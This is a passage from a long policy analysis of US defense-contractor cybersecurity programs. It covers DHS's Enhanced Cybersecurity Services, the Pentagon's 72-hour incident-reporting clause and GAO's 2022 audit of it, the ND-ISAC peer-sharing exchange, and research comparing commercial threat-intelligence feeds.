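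Netflow analysis revived the dispute. In Nextgov's *DHS-Supported Scans of Private Networks Prompt Suspicions of Domestic Surveillance* (2016), Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the program's "intimate ties to agencies and secret surveillance programs". Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had shown that the NSA relied on AT&T more than on any other telecommunications company to spy on internet traffic, and that a court had ordered part of Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Both companies were ECS providers. DHS described the providers as a buffer between the government and the traffic, but this did not reassure Tien.

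DHS replied that it had no access to any customer's data or traffic. Reporting to DHS was voluntary, and the statistics it received, such as the number of times a filter had stopped a particular intrusion, did not identify the company. Jeramie Scott of EPIC accepted that this was "a positive" but wanted to know what the providers themselves did with the information.

The critics could not point to a case in which ECS had given the government someone's private messages, but they were right that the limits could change. The 2013 privacy assessment restricted reports on matches to the time, the indicator and the sector. According to Nextgov, the assessment for netflow analysis allowed summaries that might lead DHS to investigate email metadata, web addresses or attachments. The customer and the provider still had to give permission, but people writing to the customer did not have to.

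### The last providers

DHS still had the same four providers in November 2016, when its archived program page, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, invited every US-based public or private organization to enroll. The number had started to fall by 2021, when CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* listed only AT&T, Lumen (formerly CenturyLink) and Viasat, a satellite communications company.

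| Date | Providers | Known customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | AT&T, CenturyLink, Verizon | 15 to 20 contractors |
| 2014 | Two, presumably AT&T and CenturyLink | 40 organizations in three sectors |
| 2016 | AT&T, CenturyLink, Lockheed Martin, Verizon | No public count |
| 2021 | AT&T, Lumen, Viasat | No public count |
| March 2023 | Viasat | No public count |

The missing numbers make it impossible to tell how many companies ECS protected once anyone could buy it. If the customer list had been large and growing, the agency would probably have said so. The 2021 fact sheet instead calls ECS the only commercial service that used classified threat information to protect networks. That may well have been true, but it doesn't address the provider's 2014 complaint that most of the indicators were available elsewhere.

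Getting accredited had not become easier either. Viasat's web page *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* says the company spent "several years" qualifying. The other two providers rerouted a customer's traffic through a classified facility, compared it with the secret list of signatures and sent it on. Viasat instead put a sensor at the customer's site, just behind the point where the network meets the internet, which avoided the rerouting.

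In March 2023 Viasat (2023) announced a detection service built on this sensor and described itself as the only company still authorized to provide ECS. It said the service would alert customers to threats up to six months before other commercially available indicators did. That would be a large improvement over signatures that were out of date when they arrived, and it would matter to contractors facing patient spies. But the claim comes from a press release for a new product, which gave no data, and "up to" six months could describe a single case.

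By the time ECS closed in December 2023, the NSA had been offering contractors its own free filter for about three years.

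## Incident reporting becomes a contract duty, 2013 to 2022

Until 2013, a contractor that found hackers in its unclassified network often did not have to report them unless it had joined the Pentagon's voluntary program and signed the Framework Agreement. Congress began to change this in January 2013 with a law now in the U.S. Code as *Reporting on penetrations of networks and information systems of certain contractors* (2023). It required the Pentagon to make cleared contractors report successful break-ins to networks that held protected Pentagon information. A report had to describe the hackers' technique, summarize the information they might have reached, and include a sample of any malicious software the contractor had isolated.

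A second law followed in December 2014. The U.S. Code's *Reporting on cyber incidents with respect to networks and information systems* applies to "operationally critical" contractors, the firms that the Pentagon designates as essential for moving and supplying its forces. They must report attacks that could have done harm, as well as successful break-ins. A designated shipping line, for example, must report such an attack on its booking system even if it did no harm.

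Neither law covers an uncleared machine shop that cuts parts from controlled drawings. The Pentagon reached such companies through the reporting clause in their contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, which binds any company that signs it, with or without a clearance. The clause at first covered only technical information with military or space uses. In August 2015 an interim rule extended it to other protected defense information and to the whole of any unclassified system that holds such information.

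Twenty-five respondents commented on the rule before the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016) made it final that October. Many complained that they could not tell which information the clause protected. The department agreed to mark or identify any protected information it gave contractors, but contractors had to recognize protected information they created themselves. The department also exempted contracts solely for off-the-shelf products.

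Marking is still a problem. An industry source quoted in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) said that many contractors still don't know exactly what counts as controlled unclassified information, partly because agencies don't always mark it. A company that doesn't know it holds protected information won't know that it has to report a theft.

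Small companies objected to the cost, since the clause also requires them to follow a long federal list of security measures. Commenters suggested cheap security services from universities, or a one-time subsidy. The Pentagon offered education but no subsidy. It replied that stolen technology costs the nation far more than security does, and that a drawing stolen from a small subcontractor is worth as much to the thief as the same drawing stolen from a prime contractor. This is a good argument for protecting the drawing, but it doesn't settle who should pay.

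### One incident from discovery to day 90

The current clause, the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), sets these time limits:

| Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Review the network for compromised information | None stated |
| Report the incident to the Pentagon | 72 hours from discovery |
| Send malicious software to DC3 | None stated; the duty begins once the company has isolated it |
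| Give the report number to the next company up the supply chain | As soon as practicable |
| Keep system images and relevant traffic records | At least 90 days after submitting the report |
| Give investigators access to information or equipment | On request; no number of days stated |

The Pentagon reorganized its contracting rules in February 2026, but the clause kept its number and reporting duties, according to the law firm Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

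Suppose the supplier that found a connection to rotor-bids.example in its logs has forty employees and makes hydraulic fittings for a landing-gear company, which sells to a prime contractor. At 10 a.m. on a Friday, its technicians find the unfamiliar program on an engineer's workstation.

On Friday morning, the company has to decide whether the clause applies. A cyber incident includes anything done through a network that has an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information, so the company does not need proof of theft. But the incident must affect a system that handles protected defense information, or the information itself. An incident also counts if it impairs the company's ability to perform operationally critical work. The engineer's workstation holds drawings of military fittings, so the clause applies. The report is due at 10 a.m. on Monday because the clause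 has no exception for weekends.

**Friday afternoon and Saturday.** The technicians work out which computers, servers, files and user accounts the hackers compromised. They also have to check other machines that the hackers could have reached from the workstation. Erasing the workstation is the quickest way to clean it and return it to the engineer, but the company must first make an image, a complete copy of what the machine stores, and save any relevant records of network traffic.

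**Sunday.** The company needs a Pentagon-approved digital certificate to use the Pentagon's reporting portal. DC3's *Report a Cyber Incident* lists two approved sellers and an email address for companies that need help. A company that has never bought a certificate may have to get one while dealing with the intruder.

Before 10 a.m. on Monday, the company fills in the report form as far as it can. If it is still unsure whether the hackers took the drawings, it can write "unknown". It sends the unfamiliar program to DC3, because the clause forbids sending malicious software to the contracting officer, who manages the contract and probably has no safe way to open it.

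Later on Monday, the Pentagon's system assigns the report a number. The supplier gives the number to the landing-gear company, which passes it to the prime contractor. The clause does not require the supplier to pass on the report itself, so the prime may learn that there was an incident but not what happened. The supplier has these duties only because the companies above it put the clause into their subcontracts, as they must whenever a subcontractor will handle protected defense information or provide operationally critical support.

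For the next 90 days, the supplier keeps the images while the Pentagon decides whether it wants them. Investigators may request more information or access to equipment. If the Pentagon decides to assess the damage, the contracting officer will request the saved evidence. After that period, the supplier may delete the images unless it has another reason to keep them.

### What a report can cost the company

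Beyond the weekend's work, a small company may have to hire outside investigators, and its technicians can't do their usual jobs in the meantime. Companies still disagree about whether 72 hours is reasonable. When the government proposed the same deadline for other agencies' contractors in June 2026, the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days, Starks reports. An earlier draft of the proposal had allowed only eight hours and covered suspected incidents as well. One industry source said 72 hours was a policy choice, not the result of a study.

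A contractor may worry more about what the investigators will find. Suppose the hydraulics company promised to follow the government's security list but never installed some of the protections. The False Claims Act lets the government sue companies that knowingly make false claims for payment and recover three times its losses. Starks writes that the government has increasingly used the act since 2022 to punish contractors for poor cybersecurity. The company's legal problem would be its broken promise, but its incident report could lead the government to discover it.

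A contractor also takes a risk if it doesn't report an intrusion. It breaches its contract, and an employee who knows about the intrusion can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and collect a share of the money recovered. The act could therefore encourage a careful company to report, but it could also give a careless one a reason to decide that a suspicious program on its workstation was harmless.

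The company may also fear losing work, because the contracting officer who learns of the incident may later help decide whether it gets another contract. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* bars contracting officers from treating a reported incident, by itself, as evidence of inadequate security. It also requires them to consult the Pentagon's cybersecurity staff before judging whether a company complied. They must still consider the incident as part of an overall assessment, so the rule offers less reassurance to a company with other weaknesses.

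### The legal protections and their gaps

In November 2015 Congress protected both groups of contractors covered by the two laws from lawsuits over their compliance with the reporting rules. A court must promptly dismiss such a case unless the company engaged in willful misconduct. To prove that, the person suing needs clear and convincing evidence that the company acted

- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose,
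- knowingly, without legal or factual justification,
- in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

The misconduct must also have caused the injury. Very few plaintiffs could meet this standard.

But the liability protection covers compliance with the reporting duty, not the security failure that led to the breach. An engineer whose personal data leaks can't sue a protected company for reporting the leak to the Pentagon, but the law doesn't bar a suit over careless security. For the same reason, the protection would probably do little against a False Claims Act case.

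The shield also doesn't cover many companies that have to report. In 2021 Congress extended it to compliance with the reporting clause, but only for operationally critical contractors. Cleared contractors keep their protection under the 2013 law, as amended. The hydraulics company has no clearance and isn't on the list of critical transport and logistics firms, so neither law protects it, although it must report within the same 72 hours as Lockheed Martin. The 2015 sharing Act may give it some protection.

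Confidentiality has similar gaps. The 2013 law originally barred the Pentagon from releasing a contractor's own information to outsiders without the contractor's approval. Congress removed that requirement in the same 2015 act that added the protection from lawsuits. The Pentagon may now share the information with organizations whose work the incident may affect, organizations that can help diagnose or stop it, and law enforcement. It may also share the information for national security purposes, which include warning members of the voluntary program. When it does so, it must try to remove details that identify the company.

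The incident report gets weaker protection than the company's other files. The clause treats the report as information created for the Pentagon, so the government may release it for any lawful purpose, subject to other laws. A company therefore has a reason to keep its report short.

Both statutes also require a contractor to give investigators access only so that the Pentagon can find out whether hackers took its information and, if so, what they took. The clause is broader, requiring any access "necessary to conduct a forensic analysis", and a company outside the two statutes can't rely on their narrower wording.

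### The 2022 audit

The best evidence on how the duty worked comes from GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022). Contractors sent DC3 1,575 mandatory reports between September 2015, when reporting under the expanded clause began, and the end of 2021. Some reports were updates, so GAO grouped the 1,575 reports into 1,443 incidents and examined a random sample of 168. Estimates from the sample have a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points.

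Contractors reported about 51 percent of the incidents to DC3 more than four days after discovery, and 20 percent more than 20 days after. The auditors allowed four days instead of three because the records did not give the hour of discovery, so some reports they did not count as late may also have missed the deadline.

Many of the reports were also incomplete:

| Information | What the incident reports showed |
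|---|---|
| Outcome | 55 percent unknown; 36 percent successful compromise; 9 percent failed attempt |
| Effect on protected defense information | 57 percent yes; 22 percent no; 21 percent unknown |
| Pentagon programs, platforms or systems | 60 percent gave information; 20 percent said none; 20 percent gave no clear answer |
| Contract details or a government contact | 87 percent included; 13 percent missing |

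Some of these gaps arose because companies had only three days to report. DC3 officials considered it unrealistic to expect a company to know everything by then. Contractors told GAO that the deadline was reasonable for a first report, but that they had little to say that early. These contractors came from seven companies in the voluntary program, so they were probably more willing to report than most.

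But the 72-hour deadline can't explain why the information was still missing later. The auditors used the latest version of each report, and more than half of the outcomes were still unknown. Only about 11 percent of the reports included a follow-up. DC3's analysts contacted companies for more details, which took a lot of work, and some companies did not respond.

Companies also disagreed about when the reporting period began. Some counted from the day an internal review confirmed the incident, which could delay a report by several weeks. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. Several contractors found the code on their systems but did not report it, because they had not seen it run or take any data. Code that could give Russian intelligence hidden access to a system would seem to have a "potentially adverse effect", and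 prompt reports could have shown the Pentagon which contractors were exposed. DC3 officials thought the clause needed clearer definitions.

DC3 needed the reports most, but it could not penalize contractors for filing them late. That was the contracting officers' job, so DC3 had to rely on hundreds of them to enforce the deadline.

### What the Pentagon passed on

GAO found that DC3 met its own responsibilities. It notified senior officials of incidents that met the Pentagon's criteria, posted the mandatory reports on a network classified Secret, and sent copies to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees cleared contractors. It also posted a combined account of mandatory and voluntary reports on an unclassified site. The audit does not show how many reports led to warnings for other contractors, or how quickly, though these warnings are the benefit most relevant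 to the supplier's competitors.

Some contractors have direct connections to the military's network, and the Pentagon's own security teams monitor them. Those teams recorded incidents in a separate system without telling DC3 or the counterintelligence agency. DC3's officials did not know these records existed and could not say whether they would be useful. The auditors could not count the incidents that had not been shared because the system did not reliably identify which ones involved contractors.

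The Pentagon formally answered each of GAO's six recommendations with one word, "Concur". By September 2025, GAO had closed both recommendations about contractors as implemented. By then, DC3 was briefing other Pentagon offices twice a week on mandatory reports. The Pentagon had also been giving contractors talks on the importance of reporting since May 2023, and was offering eligible companies free security services. These measures are sensible, but GAO's account of them gives no new figures on late or incomplete reports, so it is unclear whether companies began reporting on time more often.

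### Whether compulsion produces better information

The case for a legal duty is that the most useful reports are often the most embarrassing for companies to make. If 57 percent of the 1,443 incidents affected protected defense information, the Pentagon learned of roughly 800 such cases in a little over six years. It would have heard about some of them anyway, because members of the voluntary program had already agreed to report them. But the hydraulics company could not have joined that program, and it would have had little reason to tell the Pentagon voluntarily that hackers had its customer's drawings.

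The opposing argument is that companies under a legal duty have their lawyers read the definitions and then report as little as possible. The SolarWinds case supports this, as do the late dates of "discovery" and the rarity of follow-ups. Contractors also sent DC3 4,371 voluntary reports over the same years, nearly three times the number of mandatory ones, but voluntary reports cover less serious activity, which is more common and less awkward to admit. GAO did not check whether the voluntary reports were more complete, so its figures aren't evidence that voluntary reporting produces better information than mandatory reporting.

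An "unknown" on the form is also weak evidence of reluctance. A small company that kept no traffic records may never find out what the hackers took. And contractors in the voluntary program could report the SolarWinds code even if they thought the clause did not require it.

The Pentagon probably learned of many break-ins it would otherwise have missed, but the reporting duty did much less to explain them. Many other break-ins may have gone unreported. The 1,443 incidents come to about 230 a year for the whole defense industrial base. Not all of its companies hold protected information, and nobody knows how many had a break-in to report, but the number seems low for an industry that foreign spies have targeted for years.

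Longer deadlines would increase the share of reports filed on time without necessarily improving the information in them. About 80 percent of the incidents in GAO's sample reached DC3 within 20 days, so most would have met the 30-day limit that the aerospace association wants for other agencies' contractors. By then the hackers might have abandoned the second domain. DC3's officials said that complete information usually matters more to them than speed, yet the clause sets a deadline only for the first report. Keeping the 72-hour notice and adding a later deadline for a fuller report would better serve both speed and completeness, though some companies would still need help with the fuller report.

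## Contractors sharing with one another through the National Defense ISAC

When a contractor reports a break-in to the Pentagon, it is telling its most important customer. The largest contractors also set up their own exchange, now called the National Defense ISAC (ND-ISAC), in which companies warn each other directly. It is as old as the Pentagon's program, and its members are all companies or other non-government organizations.

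ND-ISAC's *Full History of NDISAC* traces this model of sharing to the Network Security Information Exchange, a group that coordinated the defenses of communications and technology companies after a 1998 presidential directive on critical infrastructure. Some of those companies also did defense work, and in the early 2000s they began to share information about threats to it. In 2007 they named the arrangement the Defense Security Information Exchange (DSIE). The founding members included General Electric, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, according to DSIE's *Defense Security Information Exchange Commemorates First ISAO Anniversary* (2016).

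From 2008, DSIE was a committee of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade association. On March 10, 2015, it became a separate nonprofit corporation under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues. ND-ISAC was founded on August 11, 2017, and the vote to merge DSIE into it took place on September 28, according to ND-ISAC's *DSIE® Announces Creation of and Merger with NDISAC™*. ND-ISAC is a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization, according to ProPublica's *National Defense Information Sharing And Analysis Center*.

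After the merger, ND-ISAC admitted suppliers of every size and took on physical security and insider threats as well as hacking. DSIE continued inside it as a smaller, "selective" group, which ND-ISAC's *DIB-ISAO Transition to NDISAC* describes as existing "primarily for the traditional defense industry primes".

### Members and dues

DSIE had 70 member companies in March 2016 and 74 a year later. According to DSIE's *Defense Security Exchange Celebrates Milestone* (2017), the 74 companies had combined annual revenue of over $1.5 trillion, including their civilian business, or an average of about $20 billion each. The Pentagon's program had 176 industry partners in September 2016, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Firms Flocking To DoD Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Program* (2016). It has since grown to more than 1,300.

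The only evidence of ND-ISAC's size in later years is indirect. The industry has a policy body, the Defense Industrial Base Sector Coordinating Council, which can automatically enroll any ND-ISAC member that consents. CISA's *Defense Industrial Base Sector* lists roughly 158 organizations on the council. Some may not belong to ND-ISAC, and some ND-ISAC members may have declined to join the council. The list is also partly out of date, since it includes both RTX and United Technologies, which became part of RTX in 2020. But even 158 members would be less than 0.2 percent of the companies in the defense industrial base.

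Almost any of those companies could apply to ND-ISAC. According to its *Who Can Join?*, membership is open to contractors, subcontractors, suppliers and firms whose services any of them depend on. The forty-person hydraulics company, which had no clearance and so could not join the Pentagon's program until 2024, could have joined ND-ISAC in 2017. Banks, chemical makers and health companies with defense ties also take part.

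But it would have had to pay. ND-ISAC collected $2,914,000 in membership dues in 2024, according to a tax filing republished by Siviq, a site that profiles nonprofits. The filing does not list ND-ISAC's fees or number of members. If all 158 council organizations paid dues, the average would be about $18,000. If ND-ISAC still had only 74 members, it would be about $39,000. Small companies probably pay much less than the average. The equivalent body for state and local governments, for example, charges its smallest members up to $1,495 a year and its largest $29,995, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*.

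ND-ISAC's income from dues and services grew by about a third between 2018 and 2024, while consumer prices rose by about a quarter. That income has been flat since 2022. Unless the new members pay very little, opening membership to suppliers did not bring in many of them.

### How a warning travels

In 2024 ND-ISAC had eight employees, so most of the analysis has to come from its members. That year it paid its largest outside contractor, the software company Cyware, $228,200. DSIE had used a similar exchange system from another vendor, NC4 (2015), to send members urgent alerts.

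A Cyware sales page describes two kinds of sharing on its platform. Indicators can go automatically into the software that members use to search their logs and block attacks. Analysts at different companies can also investigate an attack together and exchange the rules they have written to detect it. The sales page is for many ISACs, so it does not show which features ND-ISAC's members use or how often.

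Suppose Lockheed Martin's mail filter catches an email inviting engineers to rotor-bids.example. A Lockheed analyst posts the domain, and other members' filters can start blocking it within minutes if they accept the feed automatically. An analyst at Boeing who finds a similar email can then ask the Lockheed analyst which engineers received the invitation and what the fake login page looked like.

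Members can have that conversation because they usually know who posted a warning. ND-ISAC says that sharing among members is "generally done with full attribution", under a mutual non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to pass the information on. A warning like the helicopter gearbox maker's could therefore include the model number, which the Pentagon's program had to remove to keep the company anonymous.

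Naming the victim also avoids the doubts that an anonymous report can raise. But a company may be more willing to put its name to a report of an attack it blocked than of one that succeeded. ND-ISAC's history page mentions a portal for anonymous sharing, presumably for such cases.

Many sharing groups label each message with a color, using a standard called the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts a message to the people who receive it. Amber lets them share it with people in their organization and its clients who need it, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within the wider community, and clear allows publication. If Lockheed marked its warning red or amber, Boeing would have to ask Lockheed before forwarding it to a parts supplier outside ND-ISAC. Asking is easy when Lockheed's name is on the message.

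### Working groups and help for small suppliers

Members also work together on problems less urgent than a live attack. ND-ISAC's *Working Groups* lists groups on subjects including cloud security, insider threats, factory equipment and artificial intelligence. The Cyber Analyst group develops standards for sharing threat information. The Red Team group helps members imitate real attackers to test their own defenses. Another group drafts comments on proposed federal rules. Members propose new groups, and the board approves them.

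Small companies have their own group, where they can compare solutions instead of each working one out alone. In March 2024 the group produced a free guide to choosing among the private assessors who check contractors' security, with a scorecard for comparing them (ND-ISAC, 2024). Members can also get training for their analysts, help with the Pentagon's security rules and mentoring from companies with experienced security teams.

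Some of the help is free to companies outside ND-ISAC. According to ND-ISAC's *About CyberAssist*, the sector council formed a task force in early 2019 to give suppliers advice and tools through a website called CyberAssist. The task force's founders were BAE Systems, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, according to Security Magazine.

ND-ISAC's director, Steve Shirley, said in CyberSheath's *How the DoD and DIB Cybersecurity Program Work Together* that small companies worry first about delivering their products, making payroll and keeping skilled people. Such a company may get more from another contractor's advice on how to spend a small security budget than from a feed of indicators that its staff has no time to check.

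### Why rivals help each other

Lockheed Martin and Boeing compete for contracts worth billions of dollars, but they have reason to help protect each other, most simply because the same hackers attack both. A group that wants fighter designs may try Lockheed this week and Northrop Grumman the next, using the same domain or malicious program. Lockheed loses almost nothing by warning Northrop, and next month Northrop may be the one to warn Lockheed. If every company blocks a domain after its first use, the hackers also have to keep buying new ones, although domains are cheap.

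Competing contractors also hold each other's sensitive data, because they are often partners on one weapon while they compete to build another. DSIE said in its 2017 announcement that members' networks contain sensitive data from partner companies. A thief who cannot get a drawing from Lockheed may find it at a partner. The five founders of the supplier task force similarly shared an interest in their suppliers' security. A machine shop may make parts for both Boeing and Raytheon, so if Boeing helps that shop improve its security, Raytheon benefits too.

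These are good reasons for a company to want warnings shared, but weaker reasons to share its own. Posting a warning takes its analysts' time and reveals that someone has attacked it, while most of the benefit goes to others. Each member could therefore do well by reading others' warnings without posting any, but if every member did this, there would be no warnings to read. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

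Attribution probably helps to solve it. In a group of 74 companies whose analysts know one another, members will notice if one of them never posts, which they couldn't do in an anonymous system. DSIE's chairman in 2015 credited part of its success to personal relationships, which its conferences helped to build, and two of those conferences drew more than 300 people in 2016. DSIE could also choose its members carefully. Attribution and selective admission both work less well as a group grows, and a bigger group has more people who might leak a warning, so it made sense for the prime contractors to keep DSIE selective when ND-ISAC opened to suppliers.

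The number of warnings each member posts is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how common free-riding is. In 2017 about 450 analysts took part, an average of six per company, though the large contractors surely had more. L-3, Lockheed, GE, Boeing and Raytheon held the five board seats, and a 15-member steering committee oversaw the working groups. Contributions were very likely concentrated in the same few companies, and some of the 450 analysts may have mostly read what others wrote.

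As a rough comparison, contractors sent the Pentagon's program 4,371 voluntary reports between September 2015 and the end of 2021, or about 690 a year. That would be about four a year per member if membership had stayed at its 2016 level of 176. But membership grew considerably, so the typical member probably reported very little.

Some free-riding does no harm. Many companies can use the same warning, and a machine shop with no security analyst has few warnings to give. Prime contractors still gain when the shop blocks an attack, because the shop holds their drawings. Free-riding becomes a problem when companies that could contribute stop, or when the few that contribute most begin to resent it. If two or three large contractors withdrew, ND-ISAC might lose much of its information even if nearly all its other members stayed.

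### Compared with the Pentagon's program

| | ND-ISAC | Pentagon program |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Membership dues | Free, apart from a digital certificate |
| Does a warning name the victim? | Usually | No |
| Main sources | Members' own networks | Members' reports, plus government intelligence |
| Sharing with outsiders | Barred by a non-disclosure agreement | Needs the government's permission |

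Kalka told ExecutiveGov that the certificate costs a few hundred dollars, so the Pentagon's program is probably cheaper than ND-ISAC for nearly everyone. ND-ISAC should be faster, because a member can post a domain without waiting for an agency to remove the member's name or clear a report for release. But neither organization publishes how long its warnings take to go out after an attack, and a company's own lawyers can delay a message to competitors as easily as one to the government.

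A company may find it easier to confide in ND-ISAC than in the Pentagon, because ND-ISAC awards no contracts and, as a private body, is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. But members have to trust their competitors to keep what they share confidential, and their legal protection for this sharing depends largely on the 2015 sharing Act.

The government's main advantage over ND-ISAC is intelligence. ND-ISAC cannot intercept hackers' conversations, so its members usually learn of a malicious domain only after someone has received a phishing email that uses it. Peer sharing therefore helps later targets more than the first. This may not be much of a drawback for large contractors, since they learned little from the NSA's signatures in the 2011 trial. Small suppliers find much less on their own, so they have more to gain from both government and peer sharing.

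### How the two exchanges connect

Government advisories reach ND-ISAC's members through its portal. The main channel for policy is the sector council. DIB SCC's *Defense Industrial Base Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2024) requires the council to work through ND-ISAC as its "operations and administrative arm". The council has a counterpart made up of government agencies and should meet at least twice a year. ND-ISAC's director is automatically one of the council's vice chairs and handles its daily communications with the Pentagon. Shirley, who holds both posts, earlier ran DC3 when it set up its program for sharing with contractors, according to NDIA's *Steve Shirley*.

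Many companies belong to both DCISE and ND-ISAC, but they cannot freely pass warnings from one to the other. Lockheed, for example, needs the government's permission to post a Pentagon warning in ND-ISAC, and ND-ISAC's non-disclosure agreement seems to bar Lockheed from giving DCISE a warning that Boeing shared there. Boeing can report its own discovery to both, but if it tells only ND-ISAC, the Pentagon and companies outside ND-ISAC may never learn of it.

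ND-ISAC reported that in May 2024 the Pentagon encouraged all defense contractors to join both ND-ISAC and the Pentagon's own programs. This suggests official confidence but does not measure results. Nearly all the praise for the exchange comes from its own officers, members and software suppliers. In 2016, a DSIE board member called it "the primary intelligence source for defense industry companies" without giving any numbers. The public record has no count of indicators exchanged or attacks stopped by members, and no comparison of breaches at member companies with breaches elsewhere. The best evidence of its value is that large companies with capable security teams have kept paying for it, though $2.9 million a year is a small sum for them.

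## Government indicators compared with what companies can buy

A contractor that belongs to neither DCISE nor ND-ISAC can still buy warnings. Commercial threat intelligence became a large business in the 2010s, when antivirus companies began selling what they knew about attackers and new firms formed to sell only that. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) puts the market at more than $5 billion and cites a 2019 survey of 1,908 technology and security professionals, in which 44 percent said their organization's main source of threat intelligence was a paid one.

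Companies found it easier to buy threat intelligence than to use it. In another survey, reported by TechTarget, 85 percent of companies considered threat intelligence important in 2018, but only 41 percent used it effectively to reduce their risk.

### What it costs and where it comes from

Sellers rarely publish their prices. Bouwman and colleagues collected 38 of them from price lists and quotations. The leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and firms that mainly combine other people's feeds charged $30,000 to $100,000. One buyer had negotiated a vendor down to a tenth of the asking price. Even so, a forty-person supplier could hardly afford a leading vendor, and it would also need someone to read the reports.

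The vendors' main advantage is their equipment inside customers' networks. When a vendor finds a malicious program at one customer, it can look for the same program at all the others, including companies abroad. The NSA can't see inside American companies' networks in this way unless the companies agree, but it can intercept the hackers' conversations.

US intelligence agencies also buy commercial threat intelligence. IC OIG describes a new program that supplies it to all 18 members of the intelligence community, partly to end duplicate purchases. The agencies would have little reason to buy these products if their own sources provided the same information.

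### How to measure a feed

Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2019 study, set out definitions that make it possible to compare feeds. Four of them matter most here:

- Overlap is the share of one feed's entries that also appear in another.
- Delay is the time between an indicator's first appearance in any feed and its appearance in the feed in question.
- Accuracy is the share of a feed's entries that belong there.
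- Coverage is the share of all the relevant threats that the feed contains.

Suppose a group of hackers uses 20 domains against aerospace suppliers in one month. Feed A lists ten domains, eight used by the hackers and two belonging to innocent businesses. Feed B lists five, all used by the hackers. Two domains appear in both feeds.

| Measure | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the other feed | 2 of 10 (20 percent) | 2 of 5 (40 percent) |
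| Entries unique to the feed | 8 of 10 (80 percent) | 3 of 5 (60 percent) |
| Accuracy | 8 of 10 (80 percent) | 5 of 5 (100 percent) |
| Coverage | 8 of 20 (40 percent) | 5 of 20 (25 percent) |

One of the shared domains is rotor-bids.example. Feed A lists it the day after the hackers send their emails, and Feed B lists it five days after Feed A. Delay is counted from the first listing, so it is zero for Feed A and five days for Feed B, but both feeds are too late to protect an engineer who clicked at once.

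Feed A's two mistakes also make it look more unique, because they do not appear in Feed B. A feed of randomly chosen harmless websites would be almost 100 percent unique.

In practice nobody has the full list of 20 domains, so coverage can't be calculated directly, but the overlap between feeds gives a rough estimate. Feed A contains two of Feed B's five domains, which suggests that it contains about 40 percent of all the hackers' domains, and in this example it does. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch carry the mark. The method works only if the two feeds find domains independently. If they draw on different kinds of victims, they will overlap less and the estimate will be too low.

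### What the feed studies found

Li and colleagues collected 47 feeds of malicious internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018, some free and some from paid services. Among addresses listed for scanning other computers for weak points, 73 percent appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88 percent for addresses listed for guessing passwords and over 97 percent in the other four categories. They found much the same pattern in data from 2016.

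To estimate how many scanners the feeds listed, researchers used a "network telescope", a block of about 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact them, so a computer that tries many of them is probably scanning. The telescope recorded more than 20 million scanning addresses in three months, and all the scanning feeds together contained less than 2 percent of them. The feeds included a larger share of the busiest scanners but still missed most. Some feeds also listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, so a company that automatically blocked every entry would have cut its staff off from ordinary websites.

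Most of these feeds were free or cheap, and a more expensive product might be better. Bouwman and colleagues could test this because one of them interned at an organization that subscribed to two leading vendors. They compared 420,173 indicators that accompanied the vendors' reports from 2013 to 2018. The vendors used different names for the same hacking groups, so the researchers matched the names and found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track.

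For those 22 groups, the average overlap was 2.8 percent for numerical addresses, 4.0 percent for domains and 2.5 percent for file hashes. The highest figure for any one group was 21 percent. The researchers counted two listings as a match even when they were almost a year apart. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average, though this is based on only 44 cases.

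### Why a further feed will look new

Across all topics in late 2018, the second vendor's feed contained 13 percent of the first vendor's indicators, and the first vendor's feed contained 1.3 percent of the second's. By the fish-counting method, these percentages estimate the share of all relevant indicators that each vendor knew about. The true shares may be higher, because the vendors have different customers and so see different victims. Both studies are also old, and vendors may have improved since.

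If the pattern still holds, a contractor that already pays two vendors should expect almost everything in a third feed to be new, whether the feed comes from the government or anyone else. This is encouraging for the government, because the vendors must be missing a great deal, but it also means that the share of new indicators in a feed is poor evidence of its quality.

One feed that Li and colleagues studied contained 944,257 file hashes that participants had shared through a Facebook exchange. Over 99.99 percent of them appeared in no other feed. The researchers checked a sample of 80,000 against VirusTotal, which runs files through more than 70 antivirus scanners. About half were files that VirusTotal had on record but no scanner had flagged as malicious. Some of these may have been real threats aimed only at Facebook, which general scanners would miss. Others were probably harmless,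 and a company using the feed could not have told them apart from the threats.

### Homeland Security's free feed

The government's largest effort to share indicators in large numbers was Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which Homeland Security launched in March 2016. A participant's computers connect to the department's, receive unclassified indicators in a standard format and can send back their own. The system removes the sender's name and any unrelated personal information. It is open to contractors, banks, hospitals and foreign governments.

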